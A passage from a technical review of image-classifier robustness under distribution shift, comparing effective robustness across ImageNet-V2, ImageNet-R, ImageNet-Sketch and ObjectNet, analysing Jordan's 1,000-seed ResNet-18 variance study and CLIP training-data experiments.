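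| Network and training images | ρ on ImageNet-V2 | ρ on another natural set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | −0.08 | +10.2 (ImageNet-R) |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | +0.25 | +11.2 (ImageNet-R) |
| ResNet-50, greyscale | +0.49 | +6.9 (YTBB-Robust) |
| ResNet-50, pixelated | +1.17 | +5.4 (YTBB-Robust) |
| ResNet-50, JPEG compression | −0.21 | +5.4 (YTBB-Robust) |
| ResNet-50, random noise | +0.21 | +3.6 (YTBB-Robust) |

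Models with large gains on renditions or video frames gain almost nothing on ImageNet-V2. DeepAugment gives effective robustness on the video frames but also gives none on ObjectNet. Among networks trained without extra data, the one with the largest gain on ImageNet-R, 22.7 points, is adversarially trained and has added layers that filter noise out of its internal signals. The three networks from the study that introduced this method range from 0.1 points below the ImageNet-V2 line to 0.6 points above it.

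Models trained on extra data, by contrast, sometimes gained robustness on several shifts. Taori and colleagues compared variants of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and the two sets of video frames. Only variants trained on more data had consistently positive effective and relative robustness on all four, and their gains were small. In the full collection, all eleven networks trained on about a billion Instagram images lie between 0.95 and 1.74 points above the ImageNet-V2 line. Several of them also lead on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with gains of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

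More data doesn't always help. Five networks pretrained on the full ImageNet lie 0.3 to 1.4 points below the ImageNet-V2 line, and several networks of this kind have near-zero or negative effective robustness on renditions and sketches. So within this group, a gain on one natural shift tends to go with a gain on another, but only roughly. The largest gain on ImageNet-V2, 2.1 points, came from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, which isn't in the group that leads on renditions and sketches.

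Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, surveyed more recent pretrained models. They set the baseline trends with 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then tested 55 models that had been pretrained on other data and fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. The pretrained models vary widely in architecture, pretraining data and training method, and the largest has a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-caption pairs.

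Some of the 55 models gain a great deal on ImageNet-Sketch, but none gains more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. The proposed explanation is that pretraining helps with kinds of images that the later training set lacks. The models also gain substantially on the 29,412 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images that a separate classifier judged to be unlike ImageNet photographs. This part of the study omits ObjectNet because the classifier found fewer than 50 of its images that resembled ImageNet's, too few for the comparison.

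Sketches leave more room for improvement than ImageNet-V2, but this alone does not seem to explain why pretraining helps more on sketches. A strong network typically loses about 9 points on ImageNet-V2 and tens of points on sketches. If pretraining recovered the same share of each loss, the best models should recover much more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked whether difficulty explains the gains within each test set. They gave more weight to unfamiliar images that were about as hard as the familiar ones, measuring difficulty by how many baseline models misclassified an image. The gains on unfamiliar sketches and renditions shrank but remained much larger than those on familiar ones.

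A large sketch gain therefore doesn't imply a large gain on ImageNet-V2. It could still predict which pretrained models gain slightly more there, but this is hard to detect when all the ImageNet-V2 gains are below two points.

Pretraining may raise accuracy partly because the pretraining images include renditions, such as cartoons and sketches. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining on Instagram images raised a ResNeXt-101's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. Pretraining on the full ImageNet, whose collectors excluded renditions, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.2%. If the Instagram images taught a network to recognize both cartoons and sketches, its accuracy could rise on both test sets without any general improvement in handling new kinds of image.

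### Is ordinary accuracy all that matters?

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that robustness has several separate components, so a method can improve one and leave the others unchanged. The competing view is that accuracy under every distribution shift follows from ordinary accuracy, so only ordinary accuracy matters and special training adds nothing dependable. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute something like this view to an early version of the work by Taori and colleagues, although the later version makes an exception for some training on larger and more varied data.

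"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced further datasets alongside ImageNet-R to test more shifts. StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops in 20 categories. Networks train on pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and the test pictures come from France, earlier years or an older camera. DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, and its test sets vary the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. It uses mean average precision as its metric, which suits pictures with several correct labels.

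The first view fits both datasets. Among five ResNet-50 networks that differ in how their training images were distorted, error ranges from 26.6% to 30.5% on ordinary shop pictures and from 55.4% to 59.3% on French ones. The two error rates correlate at 0.97. For nine networks tested on clothing, the ordinary score and the average score over the eight shifted sets correlate at 0.94. These are small groups, but the methods Hendrycks and colleagues tried hardly moved any network away from the common pattern.

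ImageNet-R provides the strongest evidence that ordinary ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully explain accuracy under distribution shift. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 92.0% on the matching ImageNet classes, almost the same as a plain ResNet-50, but it scores 46.8% on ImageNet-R's renditions, compared with 36.1% for the plain network.

The next table shows how much each of four training methods raises or lowers a plain ResNet-50's scores, in points. Speckle noise randomly brightens or darkens each pixel, and style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks.

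| Method | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shops, ordinary | Shops, France | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | −0.2 | +1.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Style transfer | −1.0 | +5.4 | −2.7 | −2.6 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| AugMix | +0.8 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| DeepAugment | +0.4 | +6.1 | −3.3 | −2.4 | +2.1 | +1.2 |

DeepAugment helps most with renditions, but on French shops it does worse than a plain network. It falls behind by a similar amount on ordinary shop pictures, so it is about as robust to the change of country as a plain network. AugMix is the only one of the four that improves every column, though its gains on shops are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each of those scores comes from 10,000 images.

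Some methods helped on several shifts. Larger networks and varied distortions of the training images helped on artificial corruptions, renditions and a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Pretraining on the full ImageNet and self-attention (layers that let a network relate distant parts of a picture) helped on the corruptions and the blurry photographs but not on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the methods that helped on all three make networks rely less on texture. That would explain why gains carry over between these shifts but not to photographs of French shops, whose architecture and design differ from those in the training pictures.

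Their evidence for separate components is weaker than it may look, because the shop and clothing networks were trained on different pictures from the ImageNet networks. The table compares each method across datasets, rather than testing a single network on several test sets as Taori and colleagues do. A method can fail on clothing because of the shift or because it suits the new task less well. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, highlights the finding that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to generalize to pictures with several labels. This suggests that part of the failure on clothing comes from the task.

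## One training recipe run a thousand times

Repeated runs of one recipe avoid the large differences in accuracy that dominate a collection of published models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Every run made 100 passes through the data at a resolution of 192 pixels, with random crops and flips and the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. The networks averaged 71.0% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Jordan also tested each one on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

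It hardly matters which of the seed's random choices varies between runs, at least on CIFAR-10. When Jordan varied only the starting weights, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points between runs, compared with 0.160 when he varied everything. He also trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, after multiplying a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. The two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Training amplifies even tiny differences, so nobody can trace a good run to a lucky choice of starting weights.

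### Luck on the test images

The 1,000 ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from real differences in how well the networks classify photographs of this kind. The rest is chance variation specific to these 50,000 photographs, so it doesn't help predict accuracy on a different set of images.

Jordan trained one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Some pairs of runs differed in accuracy by more than a percentage point on the 10,000 test images. He then split those images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average run on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points.

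His explanation is that a run's errors on different test images are approximately independent. The probability that a run misclassifies one image is about the same whether or not it misclassifies another. For example, 36.2% of the runs labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.83% did.

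If a run's errors on different test images are independent, its test accuracy behaves like the average of many coin flips, each with its own bias. For the CIFAR-10 runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. For runs he stopped after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the prediction was 0.22 and he measured 0.56, because those networks do differ in quality.

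The excess of the measured variance over the variance from coin flips is therefore a measure of real differences between networks. Jordan turns this into an estimator:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(err_S) − (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(errᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of images in the test set S. The first term in the brackets, Var(err_S), is the variance across runs of a network's error rate on S. Its square root is the test-set standard deviation, which is 0.118 percentage points for ImageNet.

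The second term is the part due to luck. The variable errᵢ is 1 if a network gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If a share εᵢ of the runs get the image wrong, the variance of errᵢ is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). This is zero when all runs succeed or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the runs split evenly. Adding up these variances and dividing by n² gives the variance that independent errors would produce.

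The remainder after the subtraction comes from errors that occur together. If some networks are better than others, a run that gets one image wrong is slightly more likely to get others wrong, and this positive covariance adds to the spread. The factor n/(n − 1), which is practically 1 with tens of thousands of images, makes the result equal to the average covariance over all pairs of different images. The square root of σ̂² estimates the distribution-wise standard deviation, which is the spread in true accuracy on the whole population of such images. Jordan proves that σ̂² is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over random draws of the test images.

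For ImageNet, the estimator gives a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.034 points. The standard deviation due to luck is therefore √(0.118² − 0.034²) = 0.113 points, so luck accounts for about 92% of the variance in measured accuracy.

### Spread and correlation on the five test sets

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) | Variance relative to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
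| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 | 1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 4 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 28 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 28 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 57 |

Networks that are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs differ much more on the three harder shifts. Jordan calculates that 50 runs will on average include two whose true accuracies on sketches are more than a percentage point apart. The pattern is consistent with a theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which a network's predictions depend more on its starting weights when the images are of a kind missing from the training data.

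The two smallest figures in the table, for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, are uncertain because a variance estimated from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 4.5%. For ImageNet, that error is roughly half of the variance left after subtracting luck, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.05 points. For ImageNet-V2, it could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.1. The estimates for the other three sets are much more certain, but the one for ImageNet-Sketch is inflated by flipped and rotated copies in the set. These copies make errors coincide, which the estimator counts as a real difference between networks. Even if every sketch had one such copy, the correct figure would still be at least about 0.2 points.

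Jordan then correlated the measured accuracies for all ten pairs of test sets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have an R² of 0.14. Every other pair has an R² below 0.01, and for ImageNet-Sketch with ObjectNet it is 0.001 (p = 0.34). Four of the ten correlations are statistically significant:

- ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch
- ImageNet-R with ImageNet
- ImageNet-Sketch with ImageNet
- ObjectNet with ImageNet-V2

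With 1,000 runs, any r beyond about 0.06 in either direction passes the usual 5% threshold, so a correlation can be significant and still account for less than 1% of the variation. The three weak but significant correlations are probably not all due to chance, because if the nine weak pairs were unrelated, three or more would pass the threshold in less than 1% of experiments.

ImageNet accuracy was the common cause of the trend among the published models, but it is almost constant across these runs. If each extra point on ImageNet brought one extra point on ObjectNet, the spread of 0.034 points in true ImageNet accuracy would produce a spread of 0.034 points on ObjectNet. The actual spread there is 0.179 points, so ImageNet accuracy would explain about 4% of the variance. Nearly all the real variation between runs on the harder shifts is therefore variation in effective robustness, which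 is hard to see in a model collection.

### How much the noise can hide

A low R² between two measured accuracies can mean that the true accuracies are unrelated, or that luck has swamped a real relation. Write a measured accuracy as a = A + e, where A is the network's true accuracy on the population and e is its luck with the test images. If the luck on two test sets is unrelated, it adds nothing to their covariance but does add to both standard deviations. The correlation therefore shrinks:

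observed r = true r × (σ_A / s_A) × (σ_B / s_B)

Here σ is the distribution-wise standard deviation of each accuracy and s is its test-set standard deviation.

The two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set show how severe this can be. They come from the same population, so each network has the same true accuracy on both, and the true correlation is 1. The distribution-wise standard deviation is 0.033 points, while the test-set standard deviation is about 0.21 with 5,000 images per half. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.16 for each half, so the formula predicts an observed r of about 0.025. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) quotes the measured correlation in Jordan's study as 3.1%, or 0.031.

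For each pair of test sets in the ImageNet experiment, the same formula gives a ceiling, the R² we would expect to observe if the true accuracies were perfectly correlated. These ceilings are rough calculations from Jordan's standard deviations, and he does not report them.

For ImageNet the ratio is 0.034/0.118 = 0.29. Jordan's text gives no test-set standard deviation for ImageNet-V2, but the part due to luck should grow by a factor of √5 when the number of images falls from 50,000 to 10,000, which makes the standard deviation about 0.26 and the ratio 0.27. As a check, *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports standard deviations of 0.10 points on ImageNet and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2 for a ResNet-50 trained with 100 seeds. They differ by a factor of 2.3, close to √5 (2.24).

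For the other three sets, the amount of luck depends on how often the runs disagree on an image. The average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is 0.064 on ImageNet. It is probably higher on shifted images, since networks trained with different seeds disagree much more there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that two ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The ranges below therefore use twice the ImageNet value for the lower ceiling and the ImageNet value itself for the higher one.

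| Pair | R² expected if the true correlation were perfect | R² reported by Jordan | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 | 0.006 | below 0.01 | no |
| ImageNet, ObjectNet | 0.03–0.04 | below 0.01 | no |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-R | 0.04–0.05 | below 0.01 | yes |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.06–0.07 | below 0.01 | yes |
| ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet | 0.02–0.03 | below 0.01 | yes |
| ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R | 0.03–0.04 | below 0.01 | no |
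| ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.05–0.06 | below 0.01 | no |
| ImageNet-R, ObjectNet | 0.13–0.29 | below 0.01 | no |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | 0.22–0.40 | 0.001 | no |
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.31–0.51 | 0.14 | yes |

The weak correlation measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy is almost uninformative. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the measured r would be only about 0.08, and a test on 1,000 runs would be non-significant about three times in ten. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would be non-significant about three times in four.

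The R² between ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy is small but significant, so it should lie between about 0.004 and 0.01, with a ceiling of only 0.02 to 0.03. The true correlation could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 in magnitude, and the uncertainty in the ImageNet-V2 figure widens the range further. Both sets consist of photographs, and it is quite possible that some runs are somewhat better at unfamiliar photographs in general. The experiment is too noisy to settle this, so it doesn't show that the two accuracies are unrelated.

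Accuracy on sketches and accuracy on ObjectNet are at most weakly correlated, even after correcting for noise. Allowing for sampling error, the observed r is at most about 0.09 in absolute value. Dividing by the two ratios gives a true correlation of at most about 0.2, so accuracy on sketches accounts for no more than about 4% of the real variation in accuracy on ObjectNet. This is the experiment's strongest evidence against the idea that some networks become more robust in general by chance. Accuracies on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R are also at most weakly related, with a true correlation below about a third.

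### The copied sketches

Jordan looked through the images and found many that resemble sketches in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. He suggests that accuracy on the two sets correlates because they are similar to each other and unlike the training photographs, so similar features matter on both. A run one standard deviation above average on ImageNet-Sketch (about 0.3 points) should be about 0.1 points above average on ImageNet-R, a modest gain even for the most strongly correlated pair.

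But the two sets also share images, and the copies may account for the whole correlation. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R are copies from ImageNet-Sketch, and that accuracy on the other 20,000 has nothing to do with accuracy on sketches. ImageNet-R accuracy is then one third sketch accuracy and two thirds something unrelated. If the 200 classes in ImageNet-R are typical of the full 1,000, the covariance between the two sets is a third of the variance of ImageNet-Sketch accuracy, which gives

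r = (1/3) × (s_Sketch / s_R)

Under the same noise assumptions as before, s_Sketch is 0.28 to 0.30 points and s_R is 0.23 to 0.27. This makes r about 0.37 to 0.40 and R² about 0.13 to 0.16, while Jordan observed an R² of 0.14. With 8,000 copies instead of 10,000, the predicted R² would be about 0.09 to 0.10.

This calculation again uses his published figures, and it depends on a guess about the number of copies. Still, it means the one strong correlation in the experiment doesn't show that networks that are better at classifying sketches are also better at classifying cartoons, toys or embroidery. Recalculating the correlation without the copied images in ImageNet-R would show whether any relation remains.

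### Repeated runs on corrupted images

D'Amour and colleagues ran a smaller experiment and found much larger differences between runs. They call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, which Google had pretrained on JFT-300M, its private collection of about 300 million images. They tested both groups on ObjectNet and on the strongest of the five corruption levels in ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the validation images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

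| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Sampling noise explains little of the variation in accuracy between runs for most of these corruptions. With 50,000 images, it can produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.22 points, and the standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images is more than ten times that. If the runs that did well on pixelated images also did well on blurred ones, the correlation would be easy to detect. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations, both between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on each corruption and between accuracy on one corruption and another. All of the 95% confidence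 intervals include zero.

The study's main weakness is its small number of runs. With 50 runs, an interval that includes zero can still extend to a true correlation of about 0.5, and with 30 runs to more than 0.6. The study is therefore evidence against a single robustness shared across all corruptions, but it can't exclude moderate links between particular ones. Jordan had twenty times as many runs but far smaller differences between them, so the two experiments have different weaknesses, and neither found general robustness.

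D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether accuracy differed between runs by more than chance would produce. They compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks, which is essentially Jordan's idea of independent errors. The spread was significantly larger than expected on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and smaller for BiT) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20 and 0.47). Two different methods thus lead to the same conclusion, that runs are close to interchangeable on ordinary photographs but differ on ObjectNet.

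In D'Amour and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy is 0.22 among the ResNet-50 runs (interval −0.06 to 0.47) but 0.47 among the BiT runs (0.13 to 0.71). A correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly high if the differences in ordinary accuracy are mostly luck. One possible reason is that the BiT runs did not all use the same recipe. They initialised ten with zeros, ten with uniform random numbers and ten with Gaussian ones, and a systematic difference between these groups could raise or lower both accuracies together. With 30 runs, the correlation could also be due to chance.

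Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, trained 100 networks of one 14-layer architecture on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but varied noticeably on 19 kinds of corruption. The aim was to test whether differences between two networks' internal signals on ordinary images go with differences in their accuracy on corrupted ones, not to compare one corruption with another.

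For each corruption, they took the most accurate network as a reference and measured how far every other network's internal signals were from the reference's. If distance mattered, the more distant networks should have lost more accuracy. The rank correlation averaged 0.06 for both distance measures they tried. For one measure, it ranged from −0.23 for reduced contrast to 0.17 for one type of noise. The same measures gave much higher correlations, around 0.5, on a set of language models, but those models ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on the shifted test. The CIFAR-10 result is only indirect evidence on whether accuracy on one corruption predicts accuracy on another. It suggests that whatever makes one run better at handling a corruption shows up only weakly in how the network processes clean images.

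### When a good run is good on several sets

Some repeated-run experiments have found strong correlations, which helps clarify what Jordan's result rules out. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of a method for improving robustness to corruptions, reports results for eight seeds of a ResNet-18 trained with that method. Accuracy ranges from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C and from 25.8% to 28.9% on ImageNet-V2 images with corruptions added. The order of the seeds is almost the same on both, and the correlation, calculated from the eight pairs, is 0.99. It stays at 0.99 without the best seed, which is far ahead of the others. Ordinary accuracy varies by only 0.3 points and hardly correlates with either.

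Here the photographs change and the corruptions stay the same, so a run that does well on corrupted validation images also does well on other corrupted photographs. A gain from the seed can therefore be real and carry over to new images. It carries over because both tests use the same shift, and a shared shift is also the simplest explanation for the link between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

A second case involves networks that either learn a general rule or fail to. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions, after fine-tuning to judge whether two shapes are the same. Each configuration had five seeds and three shifted test sets. In the two configurations that generalised best, most seeds scored high on all three sets, while one or two did much worse on all three. The seeds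 of a configuration started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. Some orders apparently led the network to a rule that works for any shapes, and others did not. No other configuration showed the same gap on all three sets, and five seeds are very few. But a task with one rule to find may well produce runs that are good or bad on every shift, which Jordan's 1,000 runs did not show.

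Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that no small change to an image will alter the network's label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that it has a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. Chance in the choice of test images explains little of a spread that large. The correlation between test sets was 0.963 in one case and 0.455 in another, and the researchers concluded from this gap that a seed's advantage doesn't reliably carry over from one test set to another.

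### One small network, one recipe and no pretraining

Jordan's ResNet-18 is one of the smaller networks in common use, and its 71% accuracy on ImageNet is well below that of current networks. Wightman and colleagues did a similar but narrower experiment with a larger network, training 100 ResNet-50s for 300 passes through the data and reaching 79.7% on average. They plotted each run's ImageNet accuracy against its ImageNet-V2 accuracy and described the correlation as limited. The best seed on one set was not the best on the other, and a run that stood out on ImageNet-V2 had average ImageNet accuracy. They took this as a sign of measurement noise. The ceiling calculated above supports that interpretation, and it also means that their plot can't show whether the true accuracies are related. Their comparison did not include sketches, renditions or ObjectNet.

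A different recipe might also change the answer. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the distribution-wise variance about fivefold, although the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. Training without random flips, shifts and masked patches produced 3.5 times as much variance in test accuracy as a recipe with similar average accuracy that used only a fifth of the data. Runs stopped after 4 passes through the training data had a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.52 points, against 0.033 for fully trained runs. If a recipe's runs differ that much in overall quality, their accuracies on different shifts should rise and fall together, for the same reason as in a collection of published models. Near-zero correlations should therefore appear only with recipes that train stably to the end.

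Pretraining is the largest gap, since many current classifiers start from pretrained weights. Fine-tuning from such weights doesn't remove the differences between seeds. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found a difference of about half a point between the best and the worst, although only the composition of the training batches and the last layer's starting weights differed. Under a shift, the size of the differences seems to depend heavily on the network. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) gives a standard deviation of shifted accuracy over three seeds of 1.32 points for a ResNet-50, 0.52 for a ResNet-152 and 0.15 for a ConvNeXt, a more recent design. The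 BiT runs of D'Amour and colleagues, however, vary more on ObjectNet than the ResNet-50 runs do.

The ranking of test sets by how much accuracy varies between runs can also change. Accuracy on sketches varies most between Jordan's runs, but it varies least in a three-seed table from *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022). The table covers a fine-tuned vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and reports standard deviations of 0.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.3 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and 0.6 on ObjectNet. Each seed also selected a different 500 classes for fine-tuning, so the runs differ in their data as well as by chance, and three runs are too few for a meaningful correlation.

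## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can also change one part of the training, most often the images, and see on which shifted test sets accuracy changes. If a change raises effective robustness on both sketches and household objects, robustness to the two shifts probably depends on something in common. The experiments below date from 2020 to 2023, and most used networks that are small by current standards.

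### Fewer images and fewer classes

Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, the last of which leaves about 40 images per class. Accuracy fell with each cut, but the networks stayed on the same ImageNet-V2 trend. They also trained networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested every network on the 125 classes that all of them had seen. Accuracy changed again, but effective robustness stayed the same.

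This is hard to reconcile with the gains of networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Taori and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that random subsets of ImageNet contain the same kinds of pictures as the full dataset, whereas Instagram adds new kinds. The other is that extra data may help only once accuracy on ordinary images is close to its ceiling, and no model trained on a subset of ImageNet gets that close. More images alone are not enough, because a ResNet-101 trained on the 300 million images of JFT-300M lies 0.23 points below the ImageNet-V2 trend.

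Both experiments used only ImageNet-V2, the shift on which effective robustness varies least. Results for the other test sets come from a study of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP loses about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12, and it also does unusually well on the other shifts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of this robustness. These were the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption instead of to the captions of other images.

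To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images. They then trained the same ResNet-50 architecture in two ways, with labels as an ordinary classifier and with captions as in CLIP. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

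| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 10% of the images | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Labels, 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Labels, all, with extra cropping and flips | 54.3 | 45.0 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
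| Captions, all | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Captions, all, with OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |

The result of Taori and colleagues holds on all four shifts for the networks trained with labels. For each shift, a straight line on the logit scale through the networks trained on 10% and 100% of the images predicts the shifted accuracy of those in between from their ImageNet accuracy. The predictions are within one percentage point on three test sets and within 1.7 points on ObjectNet. Changing the number of training images therefore changes the four shifted accuracies together, but only through its effect on ImageNet accuracy.

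The extra cropping and mirror flips had a different effect. They raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.6 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet rose to within half a point of what the lines predict. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch did not rise, although the lines predict gains of about 4 and 3 points. Results for the caption-trained networks were similar. When Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with "A photo of a" and the class name, the same distortions raised ImageNet accuracy by 8.5 points and ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 8.0, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy by only 0.9 each. Whether the distortions seem to help under shift therefore depends on whether the test images are photographs or drawings.

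### Captions, prompts and the loss

Fang and colleagues conclude that captions by themselves add no robustness, since caption-trained and label-trained networks follow roughly the same trends. In the table, the caption-trained network has 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, interpolating between the label-trained networks with 29.3% and 33.8% gives expected scores of 25.3% on ImageNet-V2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on sketches and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption-trained network scores 1.0 to 1.4 points lower than expected on the first three and 2.2 points higher on ObjectNet. With OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from the 400 million captions, it scores 1.7 points higher on ObjectNet and 1.2 points lower on sketches. Captions may therefore help slightly with household objects, but the two kinds of network also differed in their optimiser and number of training passes,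 and neither comes close to CLIP.

In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the closest, without any training on ImageNet labels. Fang and colleagues next tried over a hundred combinations of phrases, class names and random words as prompts. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the network's answers with random guesses did the same, as in the coin-flip trick that Miller and colleagues described. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures without captions also gave little or no effective robustness.

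The remaining possible explanation was the training images. A CLIP-style network trained on 14.8 million captioned Flickr images (YFCC-15M) scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the images without the text, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A label-trained network from the table with similar ImageNet accuracy would average only 14 to 15% over the four shifts, though its architecture differs. The Flickr images therefore seem to produce most of the gain without a language model, but an average can't show whether the gain is spread over all the shifts.

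Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, found that the training method matters more than this suggests. They turned captions into class labels by searching for class names, then compared ordinary classification with contrastive training. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the contrastive networks when trained on web images from two other collections, but always less robust when trained on YFCC. Trained on the same 2.2 million YFCC images, the contrastive network scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% on average under shift, while the classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%. The average under shift covers ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but not ObjectNet.

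Another experiment kept the method fixed and changed the data. It started with about 124,000 labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes and added images from either YFCC or LAION, a large collection of web images with the text that website authors attached to them.

| Training images | Classifier: ImageNet | Classifier: shifted average | Contrastive: ImageNet | Contrastive: shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
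| Labelled images only | 80.1% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 21.7% |
| With 375,000 from YFCC | 77.3% | 36.1% | 63.7% | 25.4% |
| With 454,000 from LAION | 81.1% | 43.8% | 58.3% | 31.7% |

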